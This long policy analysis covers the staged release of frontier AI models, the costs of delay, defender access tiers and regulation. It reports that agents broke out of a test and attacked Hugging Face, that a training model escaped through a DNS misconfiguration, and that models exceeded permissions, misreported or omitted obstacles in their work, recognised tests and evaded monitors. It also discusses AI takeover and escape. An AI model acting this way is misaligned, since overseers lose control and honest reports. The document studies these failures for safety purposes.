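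Defenders outside the United States also risk losing access because of a US government order. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it was hard to comply any other way. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the order showed America's allies they could lose a frontier model overnight. It also asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are turned down.

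RUSI expects such restrictions to push countries towards building their own models or relying on open ones, including China's. This would weaken future defender windows, because a developer can't give defenders a head start with a model that everybody can already download. A developer that wants defender windows to keep working therefore has a practical reason to admit foreign defenders, in addition to fairness.

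### How the two approaches converged

Neither company kept strictly to its original approach. OpenAI reserved its most permissive models for a small group of users. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a wider programme with three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | None for organisations |
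| Red Team Access | Organisations | Building exploits, testing systems with permission | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Attacking critical infrastructure with permission, to test it | 25 |

A researcher working alone can now apply for the lowest tier with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. Glasswing's members move to the highest tier. Both companies verify many defenders for ordinary security work and choose a much smaller group for the most dangerous functions.

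Anthropic's published requirements partly address RUSI's complaint about criteria. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic still decides who gets access and can withdraw it at its sole discretion. It reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government, so foreign organisations that test power grids or payment systems still depend partly on that government for access.

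## What waiting costs and who decides

In the running example, whose figures are all illustrative, restricting a benign model for a year causes a loss of 8 units, or about 0.67 a month, because most people go without its benefits. Waiting has other drawbacks that the example leaves out. Test results go out of date, and once rivals catch up, restriction protects nobody. The developer's staff move on to stronger models while the public still has the old ones, and whoever has early access gains an advantage over everyone else. Some of these drawbacks mainly affect the developer, and others affect people who have no say in the decision.

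### Evidence that arrives late

The test that catches 90% of dangerous models was worth 3.08 units to a developer that put the chance of danger at 20%, assuming an instant result. If the test takes three months, only nine of the model's twelve months of useful life remain when the developer acts on the result, so the test is worth three-quarters as much, or 2.31 units. If it takes six months, it is worth half as much, or 1.54 units.

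A developer that estimates the danger at 5% loses more by waiting, because without the test it would release the model on the first day. The table also shows what happens if a rival openly releases the same capability at month six regardless of what the developer does, with the same benefits and harms.

| Illustrative value of the test | Result at once | Result after three months | Result after six months |
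|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of danger, no rival | 3.08 | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| 5% chance of danger, no rival | 3.07 | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| 20% chance of danger, rival at month six | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 5% chance of danger, rival at month six | 1.54 | 0.14 | −1.25 |

The negative value means that the developer does better to release the model untested than to wait for the result.

Once the rival arrives in month six, restriction no longer averts harm and release no longer adds benefit. The rival's arrival therefore doesn't make a bad release worthwhile. At a 20% chance of danger, release is 14 units worse than restriction over a full year without a rival, and 7 units worse over the six months before the rival arrives. A developer that expects a rival to catch up has a good reason to test faster, but it has a reason to skip the test only if it was already inclined to release.

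The values in the table hold only if the test result is as accurate when the developer acts on it as it was when the test began. By then, attackers may have found better ways round the safeguards, or the developer may have retrained the model. Suppose that after three months the result is only as reliable as one from a test that catches 80% of dangerous models. At a 20% chance of danger with no rival, it is then worth 0.78 instead of 2.31. The loss of accuracy reduces the result's value by about twice as much as the lost time does.

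### How soon rivals catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put open models about four months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July, AISI found that two Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Amodei estimates that Chinese models in general are six to twelve months behind. These estimates cover different models and abilities, so they don't necessarily conflict. If the shorter ones hold for a dangerous capability, a developer that restricts it for a year protects people for about the first half of the year at most, unless defenders use that time to make lasting repairs.

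A delayed release also shortens a country's lead in the models people can use. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the American lead over China at roughly nine months in June 2026 and estimated that a two-month delay would reduce it to seven. He considers the first few weeks of a delay mostly harmless, because developers have other preparations to make in that time, but he thinks delays would start to cut into the lead if they often ran to months.

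Mowshowitz points out that a delay doesn't accumulate if it applies only to releases. The developer keeps training its next model on schedule, so a two-month delay makes each release two months late, but no later. Andrew Curran, a commentator he quotes, expected instead that the gap between what the labs have and what the public can use would widen steadily. Both could be right if progress is speeding up, because a fixed delay then holds back more and more progress. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a two-month delay holds back as much progress as a four-month delay would have the year before.

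### Whether delay leaves people less prepared

A wide gap between internal and public models could be dangerous in itself. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, recommends that developers not delay a public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. It is mainly about the risk of an AI system taking power, either for its own goals or on behalf of a few people.

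One argument against checking models only before public release is that the danger can begin earlier, when staff use a new model to help build a stronger one. If the first model has bad goals, it may pass them on to its successor. By the time the company decides whether to release the successor, it may be too late to intervene, because a system capable of taking over could probably also hide the problem, influence the decision or escape.

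Holding back the first model also leaves outsiders less able to help. Legislators, researchers and the public see only weaker models, so they are less likely to recognise how far the technology has advanced. Outside researchers can't study the strongest models or use them for safety work, and a few insiders have abilities that nobody else can match. The essay argues that giving a small group of partners early access misses most of the benefits of a full release.

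A single large jump may also do more harm than two smaller ones. Suppose, for illustration, that harm grows with the square of the jump in capability. If a developer releases two generations of a model, each a jump of one unit, and people adapt in between, the total harm is 1² + 1² = 2. If it releases only the second, the jump is two units and the harm is 2² = 4.

Waiting helps if defenders use the time to prepare. In this illustration, holding back the first generation is better if their preparation prevents more than half of the harm from the larger jump. Mozilla prepared in this way when it repaired Firefox during Project Glasswing. If nobody outside the company repairs anything during the wait, the delay just makes the eventual jump bigger.

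The essay argues that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful over longer periods. It says faster AI research is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, since rivals can use a public model to automate their own work or can train on its answers. On balance, the essay tentatively supports release, partly on the grounds that models like Mythos pose little risk of global catastrophe. Near-term misuse would matter much more for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

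The argument is also only against delaying release without slowing internal use. A developer that accepts it could narrow the gap by slowing its internal use instead of releasing sooner. The essay suggests that, once models are nearly able to automate AI research, companies should release each one publicly before using it for that research.

### What safety research can achieve in the time

Li Gan's model makes the value of delay depend on how productive safety research is. It concerns the pace at which a company develops AI, not when it releases a model, and the catastrophe in it is a permanent loss of human control. The company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. Each month, the rate at which catastrophe arrives is

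(h + kv)e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from having a model of the current capability, v is how fast capability is rising, and k is the danger from each unit of increase. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A pause removes the danger from new advances but not from the existing model.

If the company later resumes development exactly where it left off, a short pause reduces the total danger, per month of waiting, by about

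mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is all the danger still to come, and w is the monthly danger from the current model. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months, and at the start a month's delay is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value turns negative shortly before month 16. By then the current model is itself very dangerous, and there is less danger ahead for new knowledge to prevent.

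The main result is that a regulator can keep both a ceiling on the monthly danger and a limit on how far development falls behind only if safety research is productive enough. In the scenario, the final model's danger is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, so the total is at least 17.2 months, and the two promises allow 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

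One workable policy is to do only safety research for a year, then resume development while still giving all spare computing power to safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed benchmark. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

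If safety research achieves nothing, a permanent cap on the share of computing power that goes to capability research raises the risk, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level. An early pause can help a little even then, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the more dangerous levels faster.

Gan takes the scenario's main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as judgements rather than estimates, so the percentages are only as reliable as those judgements. The comparison between m and w also applies to release decisions, where m would be the improvement in safeguards and defences during a month of waiting, and w would be the risk from the company's own use of the model. Nobody has measured either, but a developer that announces a delay can at least say how it will use the time.

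### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

The pause in general releases that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 came with two other delays. The company moved its next model's pre-training, the initial stage of training, from November to January. It will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the 14-day wait doesn't apply to security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared the model for internal use.

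Anthropic said it would use the training delay to work on safety and security. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to that work, according to Mathur, and has set up restricted computing clusters that make its model weights harder to steal. If Amodei isn't satisfied with the progress by January, he may extend the delay, Johnson reports.

The costs Amodei names fall mostly on Anthropic. He writes of "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". In another passage, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says the company has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. His reasons for opposing a complete stop to AI development concern everyone. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the technology will bring great benefits.

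In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished the first version of Claude but held it back for more safety testing, partly because Amodei didn't want to set off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In 2024 Amodei still suspected the decision had been right, but he told the magazine that "it's not totally clear-cut".

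Outsiders can't easily check the latest delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. The company's prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it adds that Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its stock-market debut, so the products that would earn money that quarter arrived on time.

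The November plan is closer to what *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends than the restriction of Mythos Preview was, because Anthropic slowed its training and internal use as well as its releases. The gap between internal and public models could still widen, since the pause in general releases has no announced end and the delays to training and internal use are short. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

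### Whose costs count

A developer's losses from waiting differ from the public's. If a customer gives up on a delayed model and buys an equally good one from a rival, the developer loses money but the public loses nothing. Suppose the developer in the running example would lose 4 units of business this way and counts that loss alongside everyone else's gains and losses. It would then release the model if the chance of danger were 10.9% or lower, while the public's limit is 7.3%.

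Developers can also be biased toward caution. A developer that received only a tenth of the 8-unit gain from releasing a benign model, but expected to bear the whole 102-unit loss from releasing a dangerous one, would hold back if the probability of danger were above about 0.8%. Most developers probably lean toward the opposite bias, since no company could pay for a large disaster. But after a public scandal, a developer may become too cautious about small harms that people would blame on it, while remaining too relaxed about the largest ones.

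### When any one developer can release

Even developers that weigh the costs exactly as the public would can release too often as a group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each makes some error in judging whether it is worthwhile. The action happens if just one of them favours it, so the most optimistic person decides for the group. The larger the group, the more likely somebody's estimate is to be far too optimistic.

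Suppose several developers have the same capability, with a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Each runs the 90% test once and releases its model if the test finds no danger. A single release is enough to cause the full benefit or the full harm. The results below are again illustrative and assume that the tests' errors are independent.

| Number of developers | Chance that somebody releases, if the capability is dangerous | Value of this policy compared with everyone restricting |
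|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.08 |
| 2 | 19% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 34% | −0.63 |
| 5 | 41% | −1.96 |

Each developer here follows the rule that would be best if it were the only one, but with four developers, the world would be better off if they had all restricted their models without testing. The arithmetic is the same as for a single developer that reruns a test until its model passes. But if all the developers' tests miss the same dangerous models, adding developers doesn't increase the risk.

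Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each person becomes less willing to act alone. They could, for example, share their evidence first, go along with the majority, or consider what the others' restraint suggests about the danger. In the example, a developer whose test raises no flag puts the chance of danger at about 3%, which is low enough for release. If the developer learns that one other developer ran an equally good test and got a flag, the chance rises to 12.3% and it should restrict. It needs to know why the other developer held back, because a rival that did so for lack of computing power to serve customers has given no evidence about danger.

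The same problem arises in reverse when any one body can block a release. If five agencies must all approve a benign model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, at least one will refuse about 41% of the time.

### A promise that depends on the lead

Competition also affects what developers promise. According to TIME, Amodei hoped in 2024 that Anthropic's policy of tying releases to safety measures would push competitors to make similar commitments. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

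A reasonable argument for the change is that if a rival is about to offer the same capability, a pause by one company averts little harm and may leave a less careful company in front. But if two companies promise to pause only when they have a significant lead, neither has to pause while they are level, even if both would prefer that both did.

Anthropic's delays in November show that a developer can slow down without such a promise, but it can also speed up again whenever it likes. According to Mathur, Amodei argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough because one company that ignores the standards could put the public at risk even if most others follow them. A rule that binds every frontier company would solve this problem within the country that makes it, but not between countries.

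### Governments as gatekeepers

In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a preview for selected customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman said publicly that OpenAI didn't prefer this arrangement for the long term but would work with the government on a better one.

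A government doesn't lose customers by waiting, and it can hold rival developers to the same rule. But Mowshowitz objects that officials made these decisions case by case, without a published procedure, and that outsiders didn't know what counted as Mythos-like. He expected officials to use control over access as leverage in other disputes. A government that hands out scarce access then holds some of the power that comes with it. The request also applied only to release, so OpenAI could keep developing stronger models and using them internally.

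Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the authorities, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though a recall comes too late for weights that people have already downloaded. Because these powers are written into law, companies know about them in advance, which was not the case in the United States in June.

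*Beware delaying public deployment* raises the concern that laws like this one delay public release more than internal use. It raises the same concern about California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model. It also criticises proposals for stronger liability, since a company that keeps a model in-house is unlikely to cause the kind of direct harm that leads to a lawsuit. These laws could still be worth having if they reduce misuse enough, but their supporters should count the longer gap between internal use and public release as a drawback.

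### Mandatory tests

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes certifying AI models much as the US certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. To prevent abuse, the law would limit this power to those four dangers and include protections against political favouritism.

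Amodei previously supported only transparency laws. He feared that an early law would impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers, and he acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, and cites what Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity.

His November proposals go further by letting regulators block training and internal use as well, which would address much of the concern about hidden models. A new model much more capable than earlier ones couldn't be used in research on its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying. Amodei would also have the government block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, but Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for those thresholds.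 Without them, nobody can tell how often the government would use this power.

Mowshowitz supports mandatory testing but doubts it would restrain a reluctant company. The major developers already test their models and bring in outsiders, so a law that only requires tests might change little. He also thinks companies could write the required risk reports to satisfy the law without revealing much. He says independent audits might help, depending on who does them and who decides whether a report is good enough.

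### Building the power to act later

Charlie Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, argues for "radical optionality", an approach he developed with Christoph Winter. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but build their ability to regulate later. They would protect whistleblowers, require companies to report information about risks, and make it easier to hire technical experts. Bullock thinks these steps would improve security with little harm to innovation, and make sense if there is even a small chance of transformative AI within about 15 years.

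This applies option value to government, which would keep its options open by preparing to act competently if it had to. *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper that predicts AI's largest effects will take decades, also recommends that governments make reducing uncertainty a high priority. It argues that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. People with very different expectations about AI can therefore support the same early steps.

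Bullock acknowledges that his approach won't go far enough for anyone already confident that strict rules would do more good than harm. Libertarians may suspect that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them, and Bullock admits he can't rule this out. He also accepts that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate.

That last disagreement could make the approach fail, because the power to act later is useful only if the government can use it in time. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to pass a law, while open models may match a restricted capability within months. A government that wants to be able to restrict a capability needs to decide in advance who may order the restriction and what evidence would be enough.

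## Deciding when to widen, hold or reverse a release

In the 1970s, ecologists developed adaptive management, a way to run a policy while still learning whether it works. They needed it for fisheries and forests, where, for example, managers have to set this year's catch before anyone understands why the fish are declining. A developer that has opened a model to some users must similarly decide whether to widen access, hold it steady or withdraw the model while evidence is still coming in.

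The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues described adaptive management in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and Carl Walters developed its mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). A manager states the aims, lists rival hypotheses about how the system works, and derives what each hypothesis predicts for each possible action. The manager then acts, monitors the results, updates the probability of each hypothesis and revises the action. The predictions have to be made before the results are known, because people can explain almost any result once they have seen it.

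Walters distinguished passive from active adaptive management. A passive manager takes the action that looks best on current evidence and learns from the result. An active manager also considers how much each action would help them learn, and may accept a worse result now to learn faster. In the whooping crane case, restoring the meadows because that looked best for the birds would have been passive management. Killing the flies mainly to find out whether they were the cause would have been active management.

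A developer learns passively if it widens access because it expects good results and then reads the incident reports. It could learn actively by paying people to attack the model during an early stage, or by giving two similar groups of customers different safeguards and comparing the results. It shouldn't admit more people who are likely to be criminals just to see what they do, so its experiments will mostly have to test its safeguards and monitoring.

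### Why most programmes failed

Adaptive management has a poor record. In "Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?" (2007), Walters counted more than 100 attempts to use it. Most failed because nobody ran the planned experiment, and the few experiments that were run had serious monitoring problems. He blamed agencies that lacked the resources for extra monitoring, decision makers who were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of planning and running a complicated programme.

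Good monitoring is also wasted if nobody has committed to acting on the results. A manager can respond to every bad result by ordering another study, and many people will support that while the fishery or the model is making money. The plan therefore has to specify which result will lead to a change and who must make it.

### What a quiet month is worth

In the running example, the hypotheses are that the model is benign and that it is dangerous, and the developer starts with a 20% chance of danger. Suppose it has admitted an early group of users and expects an average of 0.2 harmful incidents a month if the model is benign and 2 a month if it is dangerous. (These rates are illustrative, like the rest of the example, and the incidents are too small to change the payoffs.)

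If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a month without any is e^(−rate), or about 82% for a benign model and 14% for a dangerous one. Out of 1,000 models like this one, about 655 of the 800 benign ones and 27 of the 200 dangerous ones would have no incidents in the first month. After a month without incidents, the chance that the model is dangerous is therefore 27 in 682, or about 4%. This is below the break-even probability of 7.3%, so the developer should widen access.

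That calculation assumes that the developer notices every incident. If its monitoring catches only a quarter of them, it would expect to see 0.05 incidents a month from a benign model and 0.5 from a dangerous one, which are much harder to tell apart. In general, after t months with k detected incidents, the odds of danger are

0.25 × 10ᵏ × e^(−1.8dt)

Here d is the share of incidents that the monitoring catches, and 0.25 is the starting odds (20% divided by 80%). Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

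| What the developer has seen | Chance of danger if monitoring catches everything | Chance of danger if monitoring catches a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| One month, no incidents | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Two months, no incidents | 0.7% | 9.2% |
| Three months, no incidents | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| One month, one incident | 29% | 61% |
| Three months, one incident | 1.1% | 39% |

With the weaker monitoring, the developer has to wait until the third month before a record with no detected incidents justifies general release. One detected incident multiplies the odds of danger by ten, however good the monitoring is. Cancelling out that increase takes about 39 more days without a detected incident if the developer detects every incident, and more than five months if it detects a quarter of them.

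The worst mistake here is to overrate the monitoring. A developer that believes its monitoring catches everything, when it catches only a quarter, will put the probability of danger at 4% after one quiet month instead of the correct 13.7%. At 13.7%, general release is worth about −5 over a year, compared with 2 for restriction.

The example also assumes that early users resemble later ones, though vetted users usually don't. It assumes a steady rate of incidents as well, but attackers may need weeks to learn what a model can do, or may hold back while they know the developer is watching closely. In either case, the first month would have fewer incidents than later months.

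### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI rewrote many of its rules in the summer of 2026 because it had missed a serious incident. In July, hundreds of its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until a week later, according to Forlini. During that week, the lack of alarms was no evidence that its models were safe.

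The attack also exposed a gap in OpenAI's policy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and only a model at Critical needed them during development too. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High, so the policy did not require those safeguards during the test in which Sol did the damage.

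OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed them one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rules that followed. The company had been monitoring internal use and its largest training runs, but not every run with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools.

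The August rules also commit staff to act when the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and Walters found that resource agencies could not afford this kind of expense.

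OpenAI later replayed its records of the July attack through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the engineers knew how the attack had gone when they built the system, so the replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch an attack that works differently.

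A better test came on 20 September. A model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to get onto the internet and contact a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took roughly five times the allowed time.

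So detection time had fallen from a week to 15 minutes, and the slow part was now the response. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days and built a system called Control Room, which cuts off a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That solves the problem of a slow shutdown, but it doesn't help if people spend two hours deciding whether to give the order.

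### Astra's first release

OpenAI's handling of its Astra models is the best-documented example of a developer changing its mind in steps. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a single high-level goal.

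The evidence was a few days of internal test results and expert opinion. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before, and it responded with what was in effect a precautionary classification, though it didn't call it that. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. If OpenAI had had clear evidence that Astra was below Critical, as it thought it had for Sol, it could presumably have continued most of that work.

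By 1 September OpenAI had that evidence, and it supported the opposite conclusion. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra escaped from a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, and OpenAI designated it Critical.

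This conclusion had a limited effect because OpenAI had already been treating Astra as possibly Critical for more than three weeks. The decision to release depended much more on what the company had learned about its safeguards in that time. When tested with requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also used the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

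*Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of those tests, and even a few dozen tests without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of several percent. OpenAI also designed the test around a failure it already knew about. Mint reports that the UK's AISI later ran different simulations and found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it relies on. Both results can be true, since Astra may have learned not to repeat the July attack but not become safer in general.

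OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Some cybersecurity customers got it first and other paying customers were to follow, but not people on the free or cheapest plans, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Only a small group of testers, including the US government, got the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it would extend access to them through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" (quoted by Forlini).

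OpenAI named no refusal rate or number of failures that would have stopped Astra's release, so it is hard to say what would have changed this decision. The company would presumably have held Astra back if the model had attacked surrounding systems as often as Sol did. OpenAI also named no later finding that would lead it to withdraw the model, and when AISI's result arrived, there was no published plan to compare it with.

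### Holding GPT-6.1 and releasing GPT-6.2

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. It showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

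The model had also improved by becoming less likely to give up on difficult work. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A better score for staying within its instructions and reporting honestly would have changed the decision, but OpenAI hasn't published the required score.

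Restricting GPT-6.1 to vetted users would have done little about these problems. Vetting keeps out people who would misuse a model, but a model that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did can still harm an honest customer. Holding back the whole model made more sense here than for Astra's cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

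Bloomberg (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report for the model on his Substack, thezvi, so readers can compare the reasons for holding GPT-6.1 with the results for GPT-6.2.

| Topic | Reason for holding GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported result for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within instructions | Continued without permission and used outside tools unsafely | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of work as an agent |
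| Honest reporting | Misreported what it had done | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles |
| Recognising tests | Not among the stated reasons | More signs of doing so than GPT-6 Astra |
| Evading monitoring of its reasoning | Not among the stated reasons | Better at it than GPT-6 Astra in some tests |

The extra weeks seem to have fixed the first problem, at least to the standard of the model customers already had, but they didn't fully fix the second. A model that doesn't mention obstacles may be less dishonest than one that misreports its actions, but both mislead the user about the work. OpenAI compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so outsiders can't tell how much better GPT-6.2 is than the version the company rejected.

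The last two rows are reasons to trust the reassuring results less. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use. Mowshowitz suspects that something like this happened in biology, where OpenAI's own tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra but one outside evaluator found large improvements. This is a guess, and the evaluators used different tests. But if he is right, the same score is weaker evidence of safety for GPT-6.2 than it was for GPT-6.

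When models can evade monitors, a developer needs a longer quiet period before widening a release. In the running example, the quiet period needed for general release rose from about 20 days to 78 when monitors caught a quarter of incidents instead of all of them. A developer whose models are getting harder to monitor should therefore move through the release stages more slowly.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 had become easier to trick into giving harmful help. It adjusted which requests the model refuses, strengthened its monitoring and narrowed access. In September, it had expected to extend Astra's advanced cyber functions to Daybreak Blue, but at the launch of GPT-6.2 it planned to relax refusals only for the smaller group in Daybreak Red. It also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build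 better AI. A company that only wanted to release its product could have disclosed much less.

The delay probably did users little harm. GPT-6.2 arrived between two and a half and seven weeks later than GPT-6.1 would have, depending on the planned day in October, and customers had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. They then got a model that scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Holding back a new model as a precaution has fairly small drawbacks when a company already has a good one on sale, but the drawbacks would be larger if its current model had fallen behind.

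### Three stages of review

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the company released GPT-6.2, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in isolated environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, outside people and organisations get access. The model must pass a safety review, or stage review, before it can move to the next stage. These reviews now begin well before any customer is involved.

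OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During training, when it has the least evidence about how a model behaves, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of these environments. This is a good example of active learning, because OpenAI provokes the failure instead of waiting for it. Once employees start using the model, they can connect it to the internet, the company's messages and its code. Isolation then protects much less, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own good behaviour and on live monitoring.

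Each review assesses whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

On 16 November, OpenAI also announced agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

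In September, OpenAI's chief executive promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her, along with OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Her criticism matters for stage reviews because talking to engineers can reveal things the company forgot to measure and so left out of its written records.

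### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

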